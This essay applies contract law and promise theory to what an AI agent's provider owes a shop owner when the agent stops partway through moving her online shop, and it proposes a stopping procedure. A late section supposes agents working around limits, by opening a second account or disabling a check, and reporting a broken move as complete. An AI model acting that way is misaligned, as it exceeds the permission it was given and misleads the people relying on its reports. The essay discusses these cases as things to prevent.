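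At 21:59 on Saturday, the owner's old shop is still taking orders. If the agent stops then, she doesn't get the new shop she wanted, but the agent has only withheld a benefit. At 22:00 the agent closes the old shop. If it then stops without reopening the shop, its inaction costs her $80 a day. The agent does equally little after stopping in both cases, but in the second she loses money because it had already closed her shop. An agent should therefore identify such steps in advance and avoid taking one until it expects to be able to finish the task or reverse the step.

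The distinction is less convincing when people have organised themselves around the help. A city without a water company contract would presumably have found water elsewhere. An opinion from the New York Court of Appeals (1979) noted criticism of *Moch*, including a description of it as a departure from Cardozo's "accustomed method of facing the realities". New York courts kept *Moch* but came to recognise other grounds on which a contractor may owe a duty of care to someone outside the contract.

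*Espinal* lists three such grounds. The first is Cardozo's, that the contractor carelessly launched a force of harm. The second is that the injured person relied to her detriment on the contractor continuing its work. The third is that the contractor had completely taken over the other party's duty to keep a place safe, as when a company took on all of a hospital's maintenance and a wall fan fell on a nurse.

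Violeta Espinal had slipped on ice in her employer's car park and sued the company that ploughed it, but she failed on every ground. The company had cleared the snow as agreed and had not made the ice worse. She did not claim to have relied on the company to keep doing the work, and its contract left most of the responsibility with the owner of the car park. Under that contract, the company had to plough only after more than three inches of snow had fallen, and the owner had to inspect the property within 12 hours of the work and report any defect at once.

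These cases are useful here only as analogies, because they concern injured strangers and our owner has an agreement with the provider. Closing the shop resembles launching a harm. The owner turned down the contractor because she relied on the work continuing, which Cardozo's test alone would not cover. The phrase "Moves your shop while you sleep" encourages her to hand over the job of watching, much as the hospital handed over its maintenance. A provider that wants her to keep that job could copy the snow contract and ask her to check the old shop by 08:00 on Sunday. She would need to know this on Saturday night, so a clause in the licence agreement is not enough.

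### How a lawyer withdraws

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.16, which states adopt in their own versions, requires a lawyer who withdraws from a case to take reasonably practicable steps to protect the client's interests. The rule's examples are giving reasonable notice, allowing time to hire another lawyer, handing over papers and property that belong to the client, and refunding any part of an advance fee that the lawyer hasn't earned.

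This rule is a better model for an agent than a damages rule because it covers what to do while leaving and doesn't depend on fault. Under a comment to the rule, even a lawyer who has been unfairly dismissed must take reasonable steps to reduce the consequences for the client. Likewise, an agent whose user angrily cancels the job at 22:30 should tell her that the old shop is closed and offer to reopen it.

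Most of the rule's requirements are meant to help the next lawyer take over. If the new lawyer has enough time and the right papers, the client may lose little by the change. The rule doesn't require the departing lawyer to win the case, or to pay the client for having turned down another lawyer a year earlier. It also lets a lawyer leave for any reason if he can do so without material harm to the client, which is close to a safe stopping point. In a court case, he may need the judge's permission, and if the judge refuses, he has to continue even if he has a good reason to leave.

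Giving notice is harder for an agent than for a lawyer, who can usually give weeks of it. The agent in our example has an hour between closing the shop and stopping. But an agent can rehearse much of the job before the client commits herself, which few lawyers can do.

### Warning her while it still helps

The value of a warning depends on what the owner can still do when she gets it. Suppose the old platform will block the copying after 60% of the catalogue, and a trial run on Thursday would have revealed this. Without the trial, the agent closes the old shop on Saturday night, hits the block and stops without reopening the shop. Whenever the owner learns of the problem, she immediately reopens the old shop if it is closed, gets her fee back and hires the contractor. If nobody tells her, she finds out on Tuesday at 08:00.

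| When she hears | Contractor's price | Lost sales | Where she ends up | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, before she answers the contractor | $400 | $0 | $650 | $460 |
| After turning him down, but by Sunday at 08:00 | $700 | $0 | $350 | $160 |
| Monday at 08:00 | $700 | $80 | $270 | $80 |
| Tuesday at 08:00 | $700 | $160 | $190 | $0 |

The last column compares each result with Tuesday's. Most of the value disappears when she turns the contractor down, before the agent has begun the job. Then nothing changes for more than a day, and after Sunday at 08:00 she loses another $80 each day. An agent that knows these deadlines should test the step most likely to fail while the contractor's offer is still open, even if starting with the easy products would be more natural.

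The warning helps her only if she reads it in time, so an email sent on Saturday at 23:00 is no use if she opens it on Monday. She loses nothing by sleeping until 07:00, so the agent needn't wake her if it can be sure of reaching her then. An agent that is about to shut down can't be sure of reaching her later, so it should send the message before it stops and ask the provider's night staff, if there are any, to reach her.

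Early warnings are less certain than late ones, and too many of them would be a nuisance. On the figures given earlier, the agent costs less on average than the contractor if it succeeds more than about 47% of the time. So a general warning on Thursday that one move in ten fails probably shouldn't change her choice, but a failed trial run on her own catalogue should.

Even a one-in-ten risk can be a reason to keep the contractor available. If she pays him to hold his price until Sunday, she avoids a one-in-ten chance of paying $300 more, which is worth $30 to her on average. He may refuse or ask for more than that, but the provider can suggest the arrangement in one sentence, and she is unlikely to think of it herself if she believes the move is certain to work. The agent can keep other options open without asking anyone, by leaving her account on the old platform active, making sure she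 keeps the passwords to both shops, and not sending customers to the new address until the new shop works.

She may also take on new commitments during the job. If the agent tells her at 20:00 on Saturday that everything is going well, she may announce the new shop to her customers at 20:05. An agent that has begun to doubt whether it can finish should say so in its next progress report, before it decides to stop. It could tell her, "I've copied 60% of the products, and the platform is now rejecting about half of my requests, so please don't announce the new shop yet." If she saw only a progress bar at 60%, she would assume that the rest will go the same way.

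When the agent stops, it can reduce the cost of having turned the contractor down by making his job easier, as a lawyer does by handing over the file. It should give the owner the copied products in a form the contractor can use, a list of what is missing, and an account of the commands that the old platform rejected. The copies alone may save him little work, since he would have to check every one before trusting them. Suppose that with a reliable list he can build on them and charges her $500 instead of $700. Her loss from turning him down then falls from $300 to $100. The agent doesn't need to move another product to achieve this, but it needs to leave time to write the list, and it should put the list somewhere the owner can reach after the agent's session has closed.

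## Coming close to the completed result

Suppose the old shop is open again, the provider has refunded the $60 and paid for the wasted subscription, and the owner never had a contractor to turn down. She is where she would be if she had never heard of the agent. But she doesn't have the new shop, which would have left her $990 better off (1,200 − 60 − 150). In legal terms, the provider has met her restitution and reliance interests but not her expectation interest. She never had the $990, though, so it isn't obvious why she should have any claim to it.

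### Why courts protect a gain nobody has had yet

Fuller and Perdue considered four answers and raised an objection to each. The simplest is psychological. Someone who receives a promise comes to think of the promised thing as hers, so a breach feels like a deprivation even if she has done nothing because of the promise. The law might base a rule on this feeling. But no legal system enforces every promise, and courts don't choose which ones to enforce by how much resentment a breach would cause. You may resent a friend who skips your wedding more than a supplier who delivers late, but a court will enforce only the supplier's promise.

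Another answer appeals to the will of the parties. On this theory, two people who make a contract create a small private law for themselves, and the court enforces it, so if A promised B $1,000, A must pay B $1,000. Fuller and Perdue replied that this private law usually doesn't specify a remedy for breach, like a statute that forbids something and sets no penalty, so a court that awarded only reliance losses would be just as faithful to it.

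The economic answer is that a society running on credit treats future goods as present ones. A signed order is already worth something to the business that holds it, so a breach makes the business poorer at once, even if it hasn't acted on the order. Fuller and Perdue compared this to trespass, where a landowner can recover even if he wasn't using the land. They also saw that the argument looks circular. If the order is valuable only because courts enforce it, its value can't be the reason for enforcing it. Courts were also awarding the full promised price long before a general credit system existed.

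Slawson (2002), in *Why Expectation Damages for Breach of Contract Must Be the Norm*, counts this charge of circularity among Fuller and Perdue's mistakes. He argues that markets and finance need contracts that bind as soon as people make them, with a remedy for every breach. The reliance measure can't provide this, since someone who backs out before the other side has done anything would owe nothing. Fuller and Perdue ended up closer to this view than their objection suggests. They thought the law protects expectations partly because society treats them as present wealth, and that society does so partly because the law protects them.

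Fuller and Perdue preferred an explanation based on policy, which they thought compatible with the economic one. People rely on a contract through many small acts and missed chances that they could never prove one by one, and awarding the full promised value is the most likely way to compensate them. It also prevents reliance losses by discouraging breaches. Fuller and Perdue compared such an award to fining a driver who runs a stop light when no other car is in sight. They added that traffic rules exist to keep cars moving as well as to prevent collisions, and that contract law should likewise encourage people to act on their agreements. A business would hesitate to rely on an agreement if it had to prove that reliance in court.

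This answer doesn't easily explain why some lawyers wanted to apply the same measure to promises that have nothing to do with trade. At a meeting of the American Law Institute, members discussed an uncle who promises his nephew Johnny $1,000 for a car. Johnny then buys one for $500. Samuel Williston, who was drafting the Restatement, thought the uncle owed the full $1,000 if Johnny had done what his uncle expected. A colleague asked why Johnny should get his car and $500 more, and Williston answered that a promise is either binding or it isn't. But Johnny has no claim unless he proves that he relied on the promise, so the difficulty of proving reliance can't justify the extra $500. Fuller and Perdue suspected that courts sometimes applied the rule out of habit, and said that some cases went the other way. Wonnell quotes a later writer, Warren Seavey, who thought the main wrong in such cases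 was causing someone to change position to his detriment, which would support an award of $500.

The argument from hard-to-prove losses also depends on the market. It works best in the perfect market described earlier, where the reliance and expectation interests are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* (2015) makes the same point about "thick" markets, which have many equivalent offers. Slawson says other scholars have convincingly shown that the two measures don't generally give the same result. The two differ for the shop owner, who stood to gain $340 more from the agent than from the contractor.

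### Which of these reasons hold for a $60 agent

Disappointment is no better a basis for a claim when the promise concerns an agent. The will of the parties is a better basis than it was in 1936, because a provider that sells the same service thousands of times can easily state what happens if the agent stops. Under this theory, the owner has a claim to a replacement if the provider's terms promise one. If they promise only a refund, and she saw this before she paid, she has no claim to anything more.

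The credit argument is weak for a job this small, since nobody lends money based on a $60 shop move. It would be stronger if she had already agreed to sell the business with the new shop included.

If ten other agents would do the job for $60, the user is close to Fuller and Perdue's perfect market. By relying on this agent she gave up a deal just as good, which supports her claim to the finished result. But she can also hire one of the others on Sunday morning and lose little more than another $60, so her claim is easiest to justify when she needs it least. Agents may be less replaceable than they look, though. If the old platform blocks all automated copying after a certain point, the second agent will stop where the first one did.

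The contractor's two quotes establish her largest loss, so proof is less of a problem here than Fuller and Perdue assumed. But she may also have made smaller decisions that nobody recorded, such as not asking a friend to help on Saturday, so the argument still partly holds.

Deterrence works on the provider, because the agent never pays. A provider that had to cover a $700 replacement after every failed move would have a good reason to run a trial on Thursday. It would also have a reason to prefer agents that don't stop, which is itself dangerous.

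Encouraging users to rely on an agent is only worthwhile if the agent is reliable enough. If it succeeds 40% of the time and the provider promises to pay for a $700 replacement whenever it fails, the provider would spend an average of $420 per job on replacements. It would have to charge more than the contractor's original $400, so the owner would hire the contractor instead. A completion guarantee makes the price reflect how often the agent fails. Without one, a $60 agent that usually fails looks like a bargain. This seems to be the best economic reason for promising completion, but it supports selling a guarantee at a stated price and doesn't show that every user of a $60 agent already has one.

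### Scanlon's two principles

Fuller and Perdue asked what courts should award. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked what we owe people whose expectations we have raised, and gave different answers for different cases.

His Principle of Loss Prevention applies when someone has led another person to expect something, deliberately or through carelessness, and she stands to lose significantly if it doesn't happen. The person who created the expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. He can do what she expects, but as Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains, he can instead warn her that she is mistaken about what he will do, or compensate her. The principle requires nothing further for an owner who has suffered no loss.

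The Principle of Fidelity requires performance. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes it in full. In simpler words, A must do what he led B to expect if:

1. he led her to expect it voluntarily and intentionally;
2. he knew that she wanted to be assured of it;
3. he acted in order to assure her, and had good reason to think he had succeeded;
4. she knew that he had these beliefs and intentions;
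5. he meant her to know this, and knew that she did;
6. she knew that too.

A is free of the obligation if B consents to his not performing, or if he has some special justification.

None of the six conditions refers to a loss. In Scanlon's example, as retold by Pomona College, a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He wouldn't have done anything differently without your promise, so he hasn't relied on it, but you still shouldn't tell the story. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen, 2011) gives the example of a mother who makes her elder son promise to look after his brother on a trip abroad. She wants peace of mind, but mainly she wants someone to look after the boy. Likewise, the shop owner wants a working shop more than she wants confidence that she'll get one.

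Not everyone agrees that a person can have such a claim without a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson saw a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker, and on views like hers a broken promise wrongs someone only if that person suffers a loss or harm. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an owner who is back where she started has been wronged.

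Scanlon defends the stricter principle by comparing its benefit to one side with its burden on the other. People have strong reasons to want assurance, and a speaker can avoid the duty by adding a few words, which in Thomsen's version are "but I may change my mind." This defence applies well to a provider, whose agent can say "I'll try, but about one move in ten fails" and lose nothing except perhaps a sale. A provider that leaves out the warning therefore can't complain much when customers hold it to "I'll try."

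Once someone has given a full assurance, though, a later warning may not release him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quotes Scanlon as saying that this can be true even if the warning comes before the other person has made any further decision. If the provider promises on Wednesday that the shop will move and withdraws the promise on Thursday, the owner can still hire the contractor for $400, so the warning has prevented most of her loss. Under Loss Prevention, the provider would owe her at most the rest of that loss, while under Fidelity it still owes her a finished move unless she releases it.

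Scanlon is more cautious about the law, arguing only that it may enforce remedies beyond reliance losses, not that it must. One of his conditions is that both sides knew, or could easily find out, what the remedy would be. That is another reason for a provider to put its exit terms on the order page.

### Whether "I'll do it" is a promise, and whose

Lewinsohn notes that saying "I will" is enough to make a promise in a suitable context, and that it is often unclear whether someone has promised. When an agent on an order page answers "Can you move my shop by Sunday?" with "Yes, I'll have it live by then", most customers would probably take that as a commitment.

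It is harder to say that the agent has made the commitment. Fidelity requires the promisor to intend things and to know what the other person knows, and whether an AI system does either is disputed. Other theories raise different doubts. Joseph Raz explained promising by the value people get from being able to bind themselves, and thought institutions with this power needed a somewhat different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on promises also describes a view on which a promise invites someone to trust the speaker's character. An agent that exists for one weekend has no money to pay with and may not be running when the owner complains.

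The provider is a better candidate. It is the kind of institution that makes binding agreements every day, it chose to have the agent talk to customers, and it knows they want assurance. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* treated the chatbot's words as the airline's for similar reasons. So if the agent's sentence is a promise at all, it seems best to treat it as the provider's.

The provider promised a live shop by Sunday, so it hasn't yet broken that promise when the agent stops at 23:00 on Saturday. It can still keep the promise by starting another agent or giving the job to its night staff. An individual contractor who walks out usually has nobody else to finish the job.

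Some confident statements about what one will do are only forecasts. Lewinsohn describes Jacob, a high-school student whose father fears he will enlist in the army. Jacob reassures him by listing his reasons not to: he opposes the war, he has bad shins, and he plans to go to college with his girlfriend. Then the relationship ends, his reasons change, and he prepares to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob met all the conditions of Scanlon's Principle of Fidelity but doesn't owe it to his father to stay home, though he would if he had promised. If Lewinsohn is right, the principle is too broad.

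An agent often talks like Jacob. When it says "Your catalogue is small and both platforms support direct export, so this should be done by Sunday", it is giving reasons to expect a result. If a reason turns out to be false, the owner can expect a prompt warning, and compensation if the forecast was careless, but it is less clear that anyone owes her the finished move. Jacob, though, was deciding about his own life and nobody was paying him, so a provider that takes $60 on the strength of a forecast has less excuse than he did for leaving it vague.

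Users may also hear promises as forecasts. Thomsen explains that, for Scanlon, a promise reassures people because the speaker shows that he thinks breaking it would be wrong. Someone who hires software is more likely to be reassured by its success rate. If so, the provider can help her most by telling her the rate for shops like hers.

A written guarantee avoids most of this uncertainty. Scanlon accepts that a promise nobody believes creates no obligation, but the law of warranties doesn't require belief. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on contract law, the court asked whether the buyer thought it was purchasing the seller's promise about certain information, not whether it thought the information was true. An owner who doubts that the agent will finish can therefore still buy a guarantee that someone will, and she might buy it because of her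 doubts.

### Ways of getting closer

The agent can sometimes go forward to a safe stopping point, a limited form of what engineers call forward recovery. This makes most sense when going back is impossible or few steps remain. An agent that has ended a tenant's old lease probably can't revive it, so the nearest safe point is a signed new lease. If our agent has copied and checked the whole catalogue and only has to point the shop's web address at the new platform, which takes five minutes, it should finish. If 40% of the products are still to be copied and the platform is rejecting requests, it should reopen the old shop.

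If another agent or a person can take over, the job may still get done on time. The replacement must not share the fault that stopped the first agent. A second copy of the same model may help if the first ran out of time or lost track of its work, but a person who can phone the platform is more useful if the platform blocked the first agent. The provider should also tell the owner which agent or person now has access to her shop.

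A partial result can be worthless or almost as valuable as the complete one, depending on the job. Sixty percent of a photo library is useful to its owner, but a shop with 60% of its products may be useless if customers can't find what they came for. Suppose, though, that the agent copied the best sellers first, and the products it has copied bring in 95% of the shop's sales. The owner could then open the new shop with those and lose about $4 a day until someone adds the rest. She wouldn't have this option if the agent had copied products alphabetically, so the order of work matters from the first hour. The owner should decide whether to open early, because a half-stocked shop can look finished to her even when customers would think it was broken.

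The last possibility is for someone to pay for a substitute. An agent with her card details could book the contractor, but it has permission to spend only the $60 fee, and he charges nearly twelve times that. The agent can get his quote and show it to her. The provider decides whether to pay him, depending on what it promised.

### The price of a substitute

The table shows where the owner ends up if the old shop reopens in time, the provider keeps its fee, and she has already paid for the new platform.

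| What happens after the stop | Where she ends up | Gap from the $990 |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent finishes the move for $60 | $930 | $60 |
| The contractor builds on the copied products for $500 | $490 | $500 |
| The contractor starts again for $700 | $290 | $700 |
| Nobody finishes the move | −$210 | $1,200 |

In the first three rows, the gap is the price of the substitute. If the contractor starts again, a payment of $700 takes her from $290 to $990. If the provider has already refunded the $60, she has $350 after paying the contractor, and $640 closes the gap. Paying her the full $700 as well as the refund would leave her $60 better off than success would have.

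A refund and the contractor's price increase would already bring her to $650, so the expectation interest adds only the remaining $340 in her case. If one move in ten fails, covering that $340 costs the provider an average of $34 per job.

In the last row she is $1,200 short, but a court wouldn't normally compensate her for losses she could have avoided by taking reasonable steps. Hiring the contractor would have improved her position by $500, from −$210 to $290. If she could easily have hired him and chose not to, she bears that $500 herself and can claim $700. If he wanted $1,300, hiring him would add to her losses, so she could reasonably refuse and claim the full $1,200, if she could prove it.

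The same rule applies to the closed shop. Suppose she learns at 07:00 on Sunday that one click will reopen it, but leaves it closed until 08:00 on Tuesday. The $160 in lost sales is then avoidable. It would not be if nobody had told her or if only the agent had the password, because the provider can't rely on steps it gave her no means of taking.

Seana Shiffrin objects that this rule lets people who break contracts make their victims work for them. The usual defence, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on contract law, is that both sides would agree to the rule in advance, because avoiding waste leaves more value for them to share. Her objection has some force here, because the owner spends Sunday morning on the phone with contractors to keep the provider's bill low. The provider can meet the objection by finding the substitute itself and asking the owner only to approve him.

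An agent can use the avoidable-loss rule in a simpler way before it stops. A second agent costs $60 and might save her the contractor's $700. It is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 9% and she would lose only the $60 if it failed. If the platform blocks every agent, that chance is close to zero and she should call the contractor.

### When the agent should not press on

The user's claim to the finished result doesn't permit the agent to do whatever would produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on contract law contrasts contractual duties with those of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must be loyal to someone else's interests. A fiduciary who promised to walk one mile may have to walk two if circumstances change, while a party to a contract owes only the promised mile, along the agreed path. OpenAI's rule that an agent must stay within its scope, even when leaving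 it would help the user, is closer to the contractual duty.

What the agent owes also depends on why it stops. If the owner cancels the job, her consent ends the duty under Fidelity, and the agent should just leave her shop in working order. If the agent stops because it discovers that the shop belongs to her former business partner, passing the work to another agent would still help her take the shop. Scanlon's special justifications include emergencies and cases where the promised act would be immoral. But if the budget runs out or the program crashes, nothing is wrong with the task, and someone else can properly finish it.

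None of this settles whether the provider should pay. Contract liability doesn't depend on fault, so a company that promised a result may owe its value even though its agent was right to stop. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that a duty to make good a bad outcome that wasn't one's fault typically extends an earlier responsibility for getting a good one. The moral force of this duty, Adams argues, comes largely from people counting on each other for outcomes. On this view, the provider's duty comes from having taken on the move, not from anything its agent did on Saturday night, so the provider can still send the contractor after the agent stops.

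Keeping these apart matters because an agent told to get as close as possible to completion has a reason to work around every obstacle. Suppose the old platform starts rejecting requests because the account has reached its daily limit. The agent could open a second account, or switch off the check that prevents duplicate orders to speed up the copying. Either step would bring it closer to 100%, but the owner didn't agree to either. Even the surgeon comparison, which warns against stopping partway, could encourage such an agent to carry on.

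It is safer to decide before the job starts which steps count as finishing and how long the agent may spend on them. If the agent is ordered to stop, or if it is unclear whether it has permission, it should stop working towards completion and take only the steps that make the shop safe, as far as the order allows. Developers who test agents should score a clean stop at 60% higher than a finished move that used a second account.

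If the provider's guarantee pays for the contractor only when the agent stops, the provider saves $700 whenever the agent carries on and reports a broken shop as finished. The guarantee should therefore also pay when the agent says the move is complete but the owner finds that her customers can't check out.

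## Choosing the baseline for a particular stop

When the agent stops at 23:00 on Saturday, the shop owner may want her fee back, repayment of what she lost by relying on the agent, or the finished move. OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models mix these baselines, and Anthropic's constitution leaves the choice to the agent's judgment. If no law or contract fixes the baseline for a particular service, someone has to choose it, and legal scholars disagree about whether some of these claims are stronger than others.

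### Whether the three claims have an order

Fuller and Perdue wrote that, by ordinary standards of justice, the need for a court to step in is greatest for restitution, smaller for reliance and smallest for expectation. They based the ranking of restitution above reliance on Aristotle's idea that justice keeps a balance of goods between people. Suppose A and B start with 10 units each. If B loses one unit by relying on A, and A gains nothing, the gap between them is one unit. If A also gains the unit B loses, A has 11 and B has 9, a gap of two, so restitution has twice as strong a claim as reliance.

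Expectation comes last because meeting it creates a new situation instead of restoring an old one. When a court repays someone's losses from a broken promise, it heals "a disturbed status quo", which is corrective justice in Aristotle's terms. When it awards the promised profit, it gives that person something they never had, which falls under distributive justice, the question of who should have what. Fuller and Perdue quote the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who said that if he breaks a promise for which he has received nothing, he only refuses to be useful to the other person.

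This ranking compares claims dollar for dollar, so the strongest claim may not be the largest. If the provider keeps the owner's $60, the provider is $60 richer and the owner $60 poorer, a gap of $120. The wasted $150 subscription leaves a larger gap of $150. The ranking is also about what a court should order afterwards. An agent that used it to order its tasks would arrange the refund before reopening the shop, even though only the refund can wait until Monday.

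The arithmetic also assumes that A gains exactly what B loses. Fuller and Perdue mention an exception, *Johnston v. Star Bucket Pump Co.* (1918), in which a building contractor recovered considerably more than his work had cost him because he had made good deals with his subcontractors. With an agent, the provider would probably gain less than the owner loses. If the provider spent $25 on computing before the agent stopped, it is $35 better off, while the owner has lost $60. The provider would return $35 under a rule that stops it from profiting, but $60 under a rule that repairs her loss.

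Craswell (2000), in *Against Fuller and Perdue*, argues that the three-way scheme is no longer useful. He finds that modern theories of contract hardly depend on it. He also finds, from the cases, that the scheme hides similarities between remedies that supposedly protect different interests, and differences between remedies that supposedly protect the same one.

Both problems come up in the shop. A payment that protects the owner's reliance interest might bring her back to $0 or up to $650, depending on whether it covers the contractor she turned away. A payment of $360 protects her reliance interest and one of $700 protects her expectation interest, but she would put either toward paying the same contractor for the same job. "Protect the user's reliance" is therefore too vague an instruction. A provider should name the losses it will cover, such as the subscription or the rise in the contractor's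 price.

In a 2001 follow-up, *How We Got This Way*, Craswell asks why the scheme has lasted. One possible reason is that people hold a simple picture in which every wrong takes someone's property and the remedy is to give it back. Another is political, since people may associate expectation damages with free markets and reliance damages with community. He finds neither view convincing. The property picture can mislead agents too, because a rollback looks like giving things back. Deleting the copied products gives the owner nothing, though, and no rollback can return the contractor's $400 offer.

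Benson (2001), in *The Expectation and Reliance Interests in Contract Theory*, defends the expectation interest against Fuller and Perdue's charge that it "compensates" people with something they never had. In *Contract as a transfer of ownership*, Benson says that compensation requires that a person already have a right against someone else, that the other person infringe it, and that the remedy put her where she would have been otherwise. Benson holds that an agreement itself gives her such a right, so damages restore something she already had. If a seller agrees to sell her a horse, she has a right against him before he delivers it. According to Benson, Fuller and Perdue assume that she has no such right until he delivers, so he takes nothing from her by keeping the horse.

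If Benson is correct, on Friday evening the shop owner had both an open shop and a right to whatever the provider had sold her. If the provider sold her a finished move, reopening the old shop doesn't even restore her starting state, but if it sold her an honest attempt, she has received what she bought. The right baseline therefore depends on what the provider sold, and there is no general reason to put expectation last.

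Fuller and Perdue could reply that this only moves the "unstated ought" to an earlier date, since somebody still has to decide what the owner acquires when she places her order. But Benson's account fits the fact that contracts bind people before anyone has relied on them, which Benson (2019), in *Unity and Multiplicity in Contract Law*, treats as something any theory has to explain. His account also has a limit that matters for free services, because Benson, as Sage (2021) reports, doesn't think a promise outside a contract transfers anything in this way.

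*The Myth of Efficient Breach* defends expectation on more practical grounds, arguing that buyers typically let a seller choose between delivering and paying the equivalent because buyers end up better off once transaction costs are counted. On this view, a seller who pays hasn't broken the contract, so the provider could properly pay the contractor's $700 instead of sending another agent. But both options give the owner the value of the move, and the choice between them doesn't entitle the provider to leave her old shop closed.

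Most of this dispute is about how much a provider owes beyond repair. None of these arguments justifies leaving unrepaired the damage its agent did to a shop the owner already had. A rule for stopping can start by requiring the provider to repair that damage, and make any further obligation depend on what the provider said and sold.

### A procedure for stopping

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) suggests using the law on human agents to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, without applying its rules directly to software. Contract and tort law can serve the same purpose when an agent stops partway. The following procedure is a proposal, not a statement of existing law.

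1. Ask the user what she wants, if she can answer before the options run out.
2. Stop any harm that is still growing, without waiting for her answer.
3. Rule out anything that wrongs other people or goes beyond the agreed scope.
4. At a minimum, repair the damage the agent itself did.
5. If the agent or its provider led the user to count on the job, protect her from the losses this caused.
6. Aim for the finished result if the provider promised it, or if the half-done state is worse than both the starting state and the finished one and the agent can't safely go back.

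The user knows things the agent doesn't, and she may want something that no baseline would suggest. For example, she might prefer to keep the old shop closed and finish the move herself on Sunday. OpenAI (2025) lists giving users the information they need to make their own decisions as one way to limit the impact of a model's errors. Desai and Riedl similarly want agents to give explanations that help users understand when and how to reverse what an agent did. When the agent asks the user a question, it should therefore say what it is about to do and whether she can change it later. The agent could write, "I can't finish the move tonight, so I'm reopening your old shop. You can close it again at any time. Do you want to keep the products I've copied?"

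The provider has a financial interest in the choice of baseline, since a refund costs it $60 and a finished move may cost it $700. Desai and Riedl argue that computer scientists' theory of agents lacks the legal duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest, and that developers should include these duties when they align agents with human values. An agent is disloyal to the owner if it asks her to choose between a discount on her next job and a second attempt without mentioning the refund she is entitled to.

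When harm is growing, the agent shouldn't wait for an answer, because waiting also costs money. It should choose the step that stops the loss and is easiest to reverse. At 23:00 the owner isn't losing sales yet, but the agent won't be running at 08:00, so it has to reopen the shop now. It should hesitate only if the protective step would destroy something. For example, cutting off a transfer that nobody can restart may do more harm than waiting another ten minutes.

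An agent should apply the limits on other people's losses and on scope before it weighs benefits to the user. If it loaded Friday's saved copy, for example, 14 customers would lose orders they have paid for, and the owner has no right to accept that loss for them. Desai and Riedl mention a company owner who honored the wrong prices that the company's AI software had quoted to customers. An agent that undoes its own work should be equally careful with people who have acted on that work.

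A spending limit doesn't protect the user if the agent may ignore it whenever it expects the user to benefit. Limits apply to emergency steps too, so an agent that has lost permission to reopen the shop should alert the owner and the provider's night staff rather than look for a way around the restriction.

Repairing the agent's own damage is a sensible minimum because the duty doesn't depend on a promise, payment or fault, and the agent can often make the repairs quickly from its log. The baseline here is how things would stand without the agent, counting only differences caused by the agent's own changes. The agent must reopen the shop it closed, but it needn't replace photos that the old platform lost through its own error.

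Always putting repair before reliance would sometimes give silly results. An agent with ten minutes left could spend them deleting harmless copies instead of telling the owner to have her contractor wait. The minimum should therefore cover only damage that harms the user. If the agent can't tell whether it caused a problem, it should still fix it when that is quick and safe.

How far a user's reliance is protected depends on what the provider did, because a provider can't guard against plans it didn't encourage and couldn't have known about. At 23:00 the agent can still warn the owner and write a list for the contractor, and the provider can handle any payment later.

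Completion comes last because it is the most demanding baseline for an agent that is already in trouble. A promise changes that order, either because the user already has a right to the result, as Benson would say, or because the provider agreed to deliver it or pay. The other reason to require completion doesn't depend on a promise. Suppose an agent updating the software in a home's heating system has erased the old version but not yet installed the new one. The house was warm before the update and would be warm after it, but now has no heating. If the agent has no copy of the old version, it should finish installing the new one.

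The procedure's main weakness is that a provider can reduce what it owes by promising very little. That seems acceptable when customers see the terms before they pay and can choose a more expensive service with a guarantee. If every provider offers the same poor terms, a regulator might reasonably set a higher minimum.

### What changes the answer

If the owner orders the agent to stop, it should offer to reopen her old shop but shouldn't move another product. Who bears her other losses depends on why she stopped it. If she stopped it because it reported that half its requests were failing, she should be treated no worse than if it had given up by itself. If she no longer wants a new shop, she bears the cost of the subscription.

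If the agent stops because it can't continue, the provider owes the user the repair. If the provider hid a known risk, it also owes compensation for the losses that a warning would have prevented.

An agent that refuses on good grounds should neither finish the job nor pass it on. A mistaken refusal is more like a crash. Suppose the agent stops moving the shop because it mistakes the owner's kitchen knives for illegal weapons. She has done nothing wrong, so she should receive whatever she would have received if the software had crashed, including a finished move if the provider guaranteed one.

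An outside event can remove a claim that looked strong. Suppose the old platform blocks all copying, whether by software or by hand. The contractor would also have failed, and if he charges nothing for a failed job, the owner would have been $150 down because of the subscription. She is in the same position after the agent's provider refunds her $60. Turning the contractor away cost her nothing, so the provider doesn't owe her the $300 rise in his price. The agent still has to reopen the shop, because it closed it.

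Payment affects the claim to completion more than the claim to repair. An agent that closes a shop should reopen it whether or not the user paid, and even a free agent can lead someone to turn down a contractor. On Benson's account, however, the user of a free agent has no right to the finished job. It isn't always clear which agents count as free, since Benson notes that a promise can be binding even if the other person only gave up something she was legally allowed to do. A user who paid no money but agreed not to use a rival service might therefore have a right to the finished job.

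Once the agent has taken an irreversible step, finishing the task may be the only way to leave the user no worse off than when the agent began.

### All the results for the shop

The table collects the results from the sections on undoing, reliance and completion. In the first row, the owner discovers on Tuesday at 08:00 that the shop is closed. In the other rows, the agent reopens it before she loses any sales. If she hires the contractor, he charges $700.

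| What the agent or provider puts right | Provider pays if nobody finishes | Owner ends up | Provider pays if the contractor finishes | Owner ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | −$370 | $0 | $130 |
| The closed shop | $0 | −$210 | $0 | $290 |
| The shop and the fee | $60 | −$150 | $60 | $350 |
| The shop, the fee and any wasted subscription | $210 | $0 | $60 | $350 |
| Her position if she had hired the contractor for $400 | $860 | $650 | $360 | $650 |
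| Her position if the agent had finished | $1,200 | $990 | $700 | $990 |

The subscription makes no difference in the last two columns because she uses it after the contractor moves the shop. The payments of $860 and $1,200 apply only if she has no reasonable way to get the job done. If another agent finishes the move for $60, she ends up with $930, or $990 if the provider covers the $60.

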